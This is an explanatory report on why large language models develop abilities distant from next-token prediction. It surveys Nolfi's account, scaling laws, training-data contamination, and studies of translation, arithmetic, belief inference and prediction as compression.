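# What enables large language models to develop abilities far from their training objective

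## What is a language model trained to do, and which of its abilities are far from that?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a piece of text might continue. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train them on a single task, predicting the next word of text that people have already written. The resulting models can also translate, add numbers, keep track of who knows what in a story, and carry out a new task after seeing a few examples of it. None of these abilities is specified in the training task, and Nolfi (2023) writes in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that they surprised even the people who built the models.

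In this report, an ability is distant if the training objective does not specify it and it helps prediction only indirectly. An enabling factor is a condition that makes distant abilities possible or more likely to develop. Stefano Nolfi, of Italy's National Research Council, proposed three conditions that would explain why models develop such surprising abilities. Other researchers emphasize different factors, such as the make-up of the training text or the design of the network.

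### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of Italy is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in the models that Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained for *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. Say it gives "Rome" a probability of 0.60 and "the" 0.05. If the text goes on with "Rome", the error on this token is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If it goes on with "the" (as in "the largest city in the country"), the error is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens the same tiny probability would score about 10.8 every time. The loss is the average of these errors over a whole body of text:

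loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, given the tokens before it.

Training starts from random parameters. A procedure called backpropagation then changes them a little at a time to make the right token more likely. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the model predicts a stop. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this loop.

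Most current models are transformers, which are networks of many stacked layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer revises these lists. One part of the layer, called attention, identifies which earlier tokens are relevant to each token and brings in information from them. The other part then processes each token separately. In the standard design, only attention moves information between tokens, so a model relies on it for anything that requires context, such as working out whom "she" refers to. The largest models that Allen-Zhu (2025) trained in *Physics of Language Models* have 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token.

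In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a fully open model on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The developers then did a shorter "mid-training" on selected scientific and reasoning material, and extended the length of text the model can take in. Post-training is the name for all later training on instructions, human preferences or rewards for correct answers. For this model, it consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

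A base model has had only pretraining. It continues text, and it may answer a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. An ability seen in a finished chatbot could come from either pretraining or post-training, so Allen-Zhu tests only base models. *Represented but misread* (2026) instead separates the two by comparing six base models with their post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training, so a change can be traced to the stage that introduced it.

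### How the loss falls with size and data

The loss follows a fairly simple formula, a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the final losses of several hundred training runs:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. L0 is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. It is above zero because a writer could nearly always have chosen a different word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. If N is small for the amount of data, more text barely helps, and if D is small for the size of the model, additional parameters are wasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls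 these situations capacity-limited and data-limited.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, redid the fit with data reconstructed from one of the original plots and found that the published constants described those data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their own optimization had stopped too early. The new constants are L0 = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97. The smaller model therefore gives the right token a probability of about 8%, as a geometric average, and the larger one about 14%. A perfect predictor would reach about 16%. The larger model takes about 4,900 times as much computation to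 train, but its loss is only about 0.56 lower.

The value of L0 is somewhat uncertain, since nobody has trained a model that reaches it. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the formula fits their runs badly when N or D is very small or very large. A variant that ties the two terms together predicted the losses of a larger model, held out from the fit, with about a third of the error. It also estimated L0 at 1.03, compared with 1.42 from the standard formula on the same runs. The loss is still very predictable over shorter extrapolations. In *Universal scaling law* (2026), runs with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters were enough to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training.

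The formula does not list any abilities. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) complain in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that the loss falls smoothly while quite different skills appear at different times, and that the curve does not show which skills are appearing.

### Near and distant abilities

There is no standard measure of how far an ability is from the training objective. The distance seems to depend on how rarely the ability helps predict the next word, how many steps separate it from that prediction, and whether the training text ever shows anyone performing it.

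An ability that matters for few tokens has little effect on the average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, which is a lot. The average loss then falls by 0.0002. A 0.5% drop in a typical loss is about 0.01, fifty times as much. But grammar matters for nearly every token.

A task that is easy for people can be far from next-token prediction if it takes several steps. A model has to do all the steps needed to predict the next token in one pass through its layers, unless the text itself contains the working. Allen-Zhu tested this with prompts that give three people's birth years ("Ann was born in 1987") and say that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). To complete a sentence giving Bob's year of birth, the model must find Ann and then her year before it produces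 any of the answer. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, no base model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt held nothing else, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text stood in between. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill.

Text shows some abilities at work more directly than others. Every grammatical sentence demonstrates grammar, but a story seldom explains that Anna looks in the drawer because she did not see Ben move the keys. The reader usually learns only that she opens the drawer, and has to infer why.

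On these criteria one can order some abilities roughly as follows, from near to distant.

| Ability | How often it helps prediction | Steps to the next word | Does text show it being performed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | At almost every token | Few | Yes, in every sentence |
| Facts | Often | Usually one, recall | Yes, text states them outright |
| Translation | Seldom, mostly in bilingual text | Several | Sometimes, side by side |
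| Arithmetic | Seldom | Several, more for longer numbers | The result often, the working less so |
| Inferring what a character believes | At certain points in stories and dialogue | Several | Mostly left unsaid |
| In-context learning | Where a text sets up a pattern of its own | Find the pattern, then apply it | The examples, but not the learning |
| Knowledge of the visual world | Seldom decides a word | Many, from scattered descriptions | No, text can only describe |

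In-context learning means performing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. If a prompt reads "run → running, write → writing, sing →", a model that continues with "singing" has picked up the task from two examples. In-weights learning, by contrast, stores information in the parameters during training, as when a model learns that Rome is the capital of Italy.

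The order of the rows is a judgment, and the middle ones could trade places. In-context learning is the hardest to place. Its simplest form is repeating something from earlier in the prompt, which predicting text very often requires. Working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples is much further from the training objective.

Liu, Sun and colleagues gave 91 small tasks to models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about twenty points during pretraining, and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on words, such as capitalizing them, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The order was much the same from model to model (an average rank correlation of 0.81). The researchers had built 38 of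 the tasks by chaining simpler ones, for instance translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of the 76 reported comparisons, the chained task came no earlier than its parts, which fits the idea that more steps mean more distance. But the other 22 went against it at least in part, and the models agreed much less when the researchers measured each one against its own best score. Order of appearance also differs from distance, because a skill may come late if it is rare in the text, has many steps, or both.

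Nolfi makes a coarser distinction. He finds it unsurprising that models acquire grammar and facts, because the training text is full of both. He finds it remarkable that a model can, for example, follow how each sentence changes the situation. Suppose a story has an open chest containing only an old key, and the hero picks up the key. A model can then recognize that the hero may next unlock the door or drop an apple, but cannot take an apple out of the chest, though no sentence says that the chest is now empty. He also finds it remarkable that models can infer characters' mental states (how well the tests measure this is in dispute), learn in context, and represent color words in ways that resemble human color perception, even when they have never processed an image.

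### Nolfi's account of indirect acquisition

Nolfi argues that predicting the next words accurately requires comprehending the words before them, which in turn requires other cognitive skills. Training rewards only prediction, but it induces these skills indirectly because any skill that improves comprehension also improves prediction. For example, the best guess at a character's next line in a story depends on what the character wants and which of the story's events the character knows about. Training a model to predict that line well therefore pushes it to keep track of goals and beliefs.

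Nolfi compares this with evolution. In his account, small molecules copied themselves, the more efficient copiers spread, and bodies, walking, flying and communication arose as side effects. The same thing happens in artificial systems. Robots that researchers selected only for success at foraging came to signal to one another, and a robotic hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube acquired dexterous ways of turning objects. Nolfi acknowledges that the processes differ. Evolution works on populations through variation and selection over far longer times, whereas training makes small corrections to a language model's parameters after each error. He concludes only that maximizing one ability can produce many others. He adds that skills acquired this way should fit together well, since each is useful for prediction only to the extent that it works with the rest.

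Nolfi points out that the more indirect the link between a skill and the rewarded task, the less likely the skill is to develop. The account therefore leaves very distant abilities unexplained, and he names three enabling factors to explain them.

According to Nolfi, the prediction error measures the system's knowledge and skills very reliably. He claims that the error falls if and only if the system's skills improve, and rises if and only if they regress.

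One argument is that human language is predictable because it is symbolic and "non-dynamical". When a robot moves about in the physical world, a tiny difference now can grow into a large one later, so prediction soon fails. Written words, on this view, do not have this problem. The claim covers only language as people speak or write it down, not everything that goes on when people use language.

The last factor is the huge amount of data available for training. Nolfi groups model size with it because he thinks the remarkable abilities appear only when both are very large. Abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones are called emergent abilities. In his conclusion, Nolfi mentions only the informative error and the non-dynamical language, so he may think scale explains less than the other two factors.

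Other researchers have suggested more possible causes, including the number of different tasks in the training data, statistical patterns such as passages that repeat the same structure with different content, and particular kinds of text, especially computer code. The architecture may matter as well. Allen-Zhu adds small connections between neighboring tokens, called "Canon layers", and reports that an 8-billion-parameter transformer then needs about 30% less text to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some of what users see in a chatbot may also come from post-training.

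### What would count as evidence

A direct way to test whether computer code in the training data makes models better at reasoning is to train two models that differ only in that one gets code where the other gets other text, then give both the same reasoning problems. A difference is more convincing if it grows with the share of code and reappears when training is repeated from other random starting values. It is even more convincing if reasoning improves by more than the fall in the loss would predict. Models that predict text better tend to do better at many tasks, as CSET notes, so anything that lowers the loss will seem to help a little with everything. If models trained without code also acquire the ability, code is not necessary for it, though it may still make the ability more likely.

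Comparing finished models takes much less compute than training new ones, but it gives much weaker evidence. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the test scores of 92 open base models from their design. Including details of data and architecture, as well as model size and number of training tokens, cut the prediction error by 3 to 28%, depending on the test. Training data with 15 to 25% code seemed to give the best balance between programming and language tasks. But they describe their analysis as observational. A developer who adds code usually changes the filtering, tokenizer and training schedule too, and people prefer to release models that turned out well. The team then trained small models to check two of its findings, and the results mostly agreed, except on one measure of truthfulness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language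 Model Capabilities* (2026) describes another problem with comparing finished models, which is that later training on the test tasks themselves distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

Such a check is a controlled pretraining experiment, which Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) define in *Train Once, Answer All* as training models from scratch to isolate the effect of one intervention in the data, architecture or objective. In one such experiment, they replaced 0.09% of a model's training text with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became clearly better at such problems than one trained without them, and slightly better even at problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. *LECAT* (2026) found that existing models are rather rigid in how they use what they know about categories, but could not rule out that the mix of documents in their training data was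 responsible. It therefore ran a more extreme experiment, training a tiny model with 68 million parameters on artificial text with invented categories such as "valins", which the model could not have read about elsewhere.

Most of the method's weaknesses come from its cost. One run of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models costs roughly $100,000, so most experimenters use far smaller models, often with a single run for each condition. Chance alone can then produce differences between conditions. *DataDecide* (2025) reports on 1,050 models, covering 25 data mixtures and 14 model sizes, with three random seeds for each combination. At a billion parameters, accuracy across runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Small experiments can also miss real effects. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Allen-Zhu's extra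 connections was mostly indistinguishable from noise, and it became clear only at a trillion tokens or more. A positive result from a well-controlled small experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a null result from the same experiment.

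## Were these abilities in the training text all along?

An ability may look distant from next-token prediction only because nobody has checked what the training text contains. If a web page gives a French sentence followed by its English version, then predicting the English words is translating. A model trained on millions of such pages has practiced translation, so its skill is not very surprising. Where this deflationary explanation holds, we don't need Nolfi's idea that the skill arose indirectly, as an aid to comprehension.

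The strong form of this explanation is that the model has seen the exact question and repeats a stored answer. The weaker form is that it has seen many other examples of the task and learned from them. Researchers can search the training text for evidence of either. A better test is to pretrain another model the same way but without the text that the search finds.

### Translation

Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, can translate even though its developers did not set out to include translations in its training text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched its 780 billion training tokens for translations in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023). Their software tagged the language of each token and flagged the pieces of text, each up to 2,048 tokens long, that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. It flagged about 1.4% of all pieces.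 Many of these were not translations; in a sample of 100 English-French cases, 55 contained things like foreign names and references, people switching languages in conversation, or unrelated texts on the same page. But a second program, which matched sentences by meaning, found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all pieces, for a total of more than 30 million pairs between English and 44 other languages.

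The number of translation pairs in a language correlates closely with the amount of ordinary text in that language (0.94). Comparing languages therefore cannot show whether PaLM translates French well because it trained on many translations or just on a lot of French. Testing this requires removing the translations from the training data.

Such experiments usually report a score called BLEU, which measures how far a machine's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text. It uses the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version (p1), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (p2 to p4):

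BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it drops below 1 so that a model cannot score well by producing only a few safe words. Suppose the human version is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat lay on the mat". Five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, one of the four triples, and none of the three four-word sequences. That zero would make the whole score zero, which is one reason evaluators pool the counts over a full test set. A good translation in different words also scores badly, so BLEU is better for comparing versions of a model on one test than for measuring quality in absolute terms.

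Briakou and colleagues first checked that the pairs were usable. A dedicated French-English translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on as many pairs from a standard translation corpus. The text also contained the usual format for translation tasks, with labels such as "French:" before the sentences.

They then trained smaller models from scratch, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and replaced the examples that contained translated pairs (0.5% of the training data) with other bilingual text. The models had to translate French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. With no examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost 7.4 BLEU (from 12.5 to 5.1), but the larger one lost only 1.8 (from 24.0 to 22.2). With five examples, the losses were 5.9 and 3.0. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on nominally English-only text still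 scored 17.3 without examples, although it could only translate from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The filters had let some foreign text through, and the experiment cannot show whether the larger model made better use of this text or of the similarities between the languages, though either may explain the result.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this experiment in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They paired English with French, German and Spanish in turn, with 60 billion tokens of web text per language, and trained four 1.35-billion-parameter models for each pair. The first was trained on all the text, and the second on the text without its bilingual documents, which made up about 2% of it. For the third, they put back only "parallel" documents, which give the same content in both languages, as in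 thesis abstracts, dictionaries and Airbnb listings. For the fourth, they put back only "code-switching" documents, which mix languages without translating, as in forum discussions.

They also gave the models questions that cross languages. In their version of a test called XQuAD, the passage is in one language and the question and answer are in another. In MLQA, only the question is in a different language.

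| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (% correct) | MLQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web text | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Parallel documents make up about 14% of bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3% of all the text, yet they restored most of the lost translation ability. Code-switching documents are five times as common but restored little of it.

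When asked to translate English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on the full text. Otherwise it mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, its translations were much worse than the other model's (7.7 BLEU against 17.4). They tended to keep the gist but lose details, for example by leaving out "immediately" or turning "his kids" into "his family".

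To find out why scores on the other tasks barely changed, Shao and colleagues checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbor in the other language, as the model represents it internally, was its correct translation. In the middle of the network, this was true 93.7% of the time with bilingual documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the rate fell from 68.7% with bilingual documents to 55.1% without them, and the gap was wider in earlier layers. Text in separate languages is apparently enough for a model to match the meanings of whole sentences, which is often sufficient to answer a question about a passage, but translation requires the exact word.

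This explanation seems plausible, but some of the stable scores are weak evidence for it. Many of the other tests use one language at a time, so they may not need any link between languages. On one test, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, even the models trained on the full text scored only 50 to 55%, about the same as guessing, so the scores had little room to fall.

The placement of translations also matters. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same English documents and French translations, arranged differently. A model trained on them as separate documents in random order reached 19.25 BLEU after 120 billion tokens. A model trained with each document joined to its translation for the first 100 billion tokens, then on separate documents for the remaining 20 billion,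 reached 34.03. Joining them throughout gave only 14.23. Side-by-side text therefore helps a great deal when separate documents follow it, but a model can also learn to translate moderately well from matching documents that rarely appear together.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied models with up to 12 billion parameters whose full training text is public. The models translated better from languages with more matching phrase pairs in that text. But the probabilities they gave to particular phrases did not correlate significantly with how often those pairs occurred, and larger models produced more pairs that no training document contained. This fits the weaker form of the deflationary explanation, in which a model learns a general skill from many examples of it rather than looking translations up.

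### Arithmetic and stored answers

An early study of arithmetic supported the strong form, in which models repeat stored answers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?". They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public text collection that GPT-J was trained on. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 36% overall, but it was 78 percentage points higher on questions whose first number was in the most common tenth than on those whose first number was in the least common tenth. GPT-J did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in the study appear in the Pile millions of times.

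A model with a general method for multiplying should do about as well with 23 as with 24, so GPT-J probably had no such method. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grew to 90 points when the researchers instead counted how often a number appears within a few words of the correct answer, as one would expect if the model had partly stored its products. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, and Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. The effect also varied by task. On addition problems, accuracy was 88% and the gap was only 17 points. When converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, GPT-J was almost perfect after eight examples and the gap vanished.

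More recent work finds a sharper split between recalling facts and working things out. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows an open model through its training and reports that how often a fact appears in the text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, in any language. Wang and colleagues likewise found that answers to trivia questions followed frequencies in the training text, more closely in larger models. They found no significant link for school mathematics problems, but their main models solved under 5% of those, so the models had little mathematical skill to trace back to the text.

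In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used models that could do the mathematics. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then read the 500 most influential documents for each question. These documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. They almost never included the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, they often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code. The models had again learned from examples of the task or its method, rather than retrieving the answers.

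Exact matches with the training text can be misleading on their own. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word overlaps between a model's output and its 4.6 trillion training tokens. In a correct solution to a competition problem, the tool found a verbatim match in the post-training data for one calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. But anyone who does that calculation correctly will write much the same line. The paper warns against assuming that matching text caused the output.

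### Test questions in the training data

If a test's questions are in the training data, a problem called benchmark contamination, a high score may be weak evidence of the ability the test is supposed to measure. Developers try to prevent this by deleting training text that shares long strings of words with test questions, but this method misses reworded versions of those questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such rewordings in all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model, and in a 1% sample of its pretraining text. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The post-training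 data also contained verbatim copies of at least half of a logic-puzzle test, an error that the developers have since fixed.

The researchers then measured how much such duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, about the natural rate they estimated, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related detective test did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model gets better at one test's kind of question and not at reasoning in general. The evidence that general reasoning did not improve is weak, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance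 on the detective test even before fine-tuning, and the test may have been too hard for it.

A high score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence that a model has a broad skill far from its training objective, though the model may still have it. A model that solves unseen questions of a familiar type has learned something, but it may be narrower than the test's name suggests.

### What a character believes

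This problem is especially acute for belief inference, one of Nolfi's main examples. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Versions of this story are common in training text, so a model may have learned the story rather than how to infer beliefs.

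To get around this, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know what the study was meant to show, write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). New stories rule out word-for-word recall, but they still follow the familiar plot, so another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, changed the plot in small ways. In one standard task, someone finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original tasks but failed altered ones like this, apparently because it gave the answer that fit the usual plot.

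Later tests of the same kind have been harder. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories that vary who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. On stories selected to be difficult for models, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. This selection exaggerates the models' weakness. Strachan and colleagues (2024) also reported that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the task, so a failure does not prove that the ability is missing.

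Right and wrong answers alone don't seem to settle the question, so Sahin and colleagues looked inside two open models, mainly one with 14 billion parameters. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw an object being moved. Attention in a transformer is divided into many separate units called heads. The researchers copied one head's output at a time from one prompt to the other and measured how the answer changed. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a belief still matched the world. Heads in later layers then retrieved the object's old or new location.

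The same experiment also used stories about photographs that had gone out of date, and Python code in which a variable keeps an old value or takes on a new one. The model used largely the same heads for beliefs, photographs and code. When the researchers took the signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories and added it to belief stories, it changed the model's answers about as strongly as the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Adding the belief signal to code had a weaker effect, about a third of that of code's own signal.

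These results count against the idea that the models merely recite the Sally story, because a memorized story would not help with Python variables. They also count against a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models do some additional processing specific to beliefs. The most likely interpretation is that the models track which information is out of date, a skill that helps predict many kinds of text, and reuse this skill for beliefs. That is closer to Nolfi's account than to the deflationary one. But the study used only a few standard story templates, and a model with this mechanism can still fail when the plot takes an unusual turn.

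### Facts that no document states

The deflationary explanation would fail outright for an ability that no document in the training data displays. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) set up such cases in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between various cities and a place called only "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no single statement revealed this. They left out every city within 2,000 kilometers of Paris, because nearby cities would have given the answer away, and added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. They then asked the model which city it was, with none of the statements in the prompt and no written reasoning.

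The model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about which food people commonly eat there, giving the right answer 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

Other tasks needed different kinds of inference. In one, the model trained on single input-output pairs from an unnamed function, such as 19 and 33, and could then often write the function as "x + 14" or invert it. It could also do this for functions like x + 883, which are unlikely to be common in pretraining text. In another task, it trained on individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model could not have worked out the answer from a few examples. The models' own estimates were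 poor, but in 22 of 24 cases the probability they assigned to "80%" was enough to tell which coin they had trained on.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead, and it essentially failed at the city and coin tasks. This suggests that the model makes the inference during training, as its parameters change, and not when someone asks the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took.

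Later studies extend this to a model's own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that models fine-tuned always to take the risky option later describe themselves as risky, although their training examples contained no such description. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act in general as if it lived in that century. But the same process also produces errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues experimented on five models and argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that these models associate concepts that occur together in training, whether or not the concepts are related. This leads to a correct inference if they are related and a false claim if they are not.

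This evidence has limits. *Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned finished models on purpose-built data sets with thousands of statements about each hidden fact. In ordinary pretraining, hints about a fact would be much sparser and mixed with irrelevant text, though the variety of that text might help. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and it was weak when the data had no name like "City 50337" to attach the inference to. Allen-Zhu's base models could hardly combine two facts in the same prompt, which also suggests that such inference does not come easily. The inference also depended on facts in the earlier training data, since a model that knew nothing of Paris could not have named it.

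### How far the explanation reaches

The idea that these abilities were in the training text all along works best for facts, which models recall roughly in proportion to how often the text states them. It also explains most of the translation ability of small models, where translated pairs, 0.3% of the text, make the difference between a usable translator and a poor one. It probably explains less in large models. The removal experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters, but the translated pairs already mattered much less at that size than at 1 billion.

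For mathematics, the strong form fits GPT-J's multiplication fairly well but fits the later tracing results badly. The weaker form fits better, because the text is full of worked examples. It may also be the better fit for in-context learning, since ordinary text often repeats a pattern with new content. Scores on familiar programming and reasoning tests are partly due to similar questions in the training data, but outsiders can measure how much only for the few models whose data are public.

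Examples in the training text only partly explain how models infer beliefs. Familiar plots seem to account for some of the success on standard tasks and for the failures on altered ones, but not for the attention heads that treat beliefs, photographs and variables alike. Examples in the text do not explain at all how models infer an unstated fact from scattered hints.

Even when the training text contains examples of a task, nobody labels them as such. In the translation experiment, only about 0.3% of the web text consisted of parallel documents, yet the models learned from that small share to translate sentences they had never seen. The deflationary explanation accounts for where the examples were, but not for why training to predict the next word turns them into a skill that works on new cases.

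## Why would predicting text reward other abilities?

Training turns examples into a skill only if the skill lowers the loss. Some skills don't lower it, although Nolfi claims that they always do and makes this his first enabling factor. Whether training can produce a skill that would lower the loss is a separate question.

### Modeling what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality" that produced it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and circumstances, so a system that captures the statistics of their writing well enough must also capture something about those causes.

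Predicting the total on a shop receipt that lists five prices could reward a model for learning to add. General knowledge of receipts hardly narrows down the total's last two digits, because they depend on those five prices. A model that cannot add therefore has to spread its probability over as many as 100 endings, for a loss of up to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A model that adds correctly has a loss close to zero.

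But the argument is about predicting "well enough", and it is most convincing for a perfect predictor. Real models are far from perfect, and they can get much of the possible improvement in prediction from patterns that are easier to learn. GPT-J was probably doing this, since it multiplied common numbers much better than rare ones. So the argument gives a good reason to think that a skill would improve prediction, but a weaker reason to think that any particular model has it.

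### Prediction as compression

The argument has a formal counterpart in compression, because any predictor can also compress files. A method called arithmetic coding does this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The encoder keeps the piece belonging to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the following token, and so on. At the end it writes a binary number that identifies the final piece. If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5 and then a full stop 0.25, the final piece is 0.125 wide, and identifying it takes about 3 binary digits, or bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the exact text.

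In general, the length of the compressed text is very nearly

bits = −[log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2) + … + log₂ p(token n)]

The compressed length of a text of n tokens, in bits, is n times the average loss per token, divided by ln 2. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, a token takes 2.84 bits on average. Lowering the loss is therefore the same goal as shortening the compressed file, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

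"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports using Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, images and recorded speech. Chinchilla reduced Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, beating the specialized formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images and recordings larger than the originals.

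Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that Chinchilla was trained on such data written out as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, since the model can pick up regularities within each 2,048-byte stretch. Compressing sound is very different from predicting web text, so this is good evidence that training on text can reward very general skills.

These figures, however, leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed file and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original. A model could also predict text well by storing it in its parameters, without learning any general rule, and the loss does not penalize storage. But a model that sees each text only once has to predict it before it can store it. Delétang and colleagues mention a measure that reflects this by adding the errors a model makes during training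 to the length of the training program, leaving out the parameters. Large networks compress better by this measure, though it requires training the model during compression.

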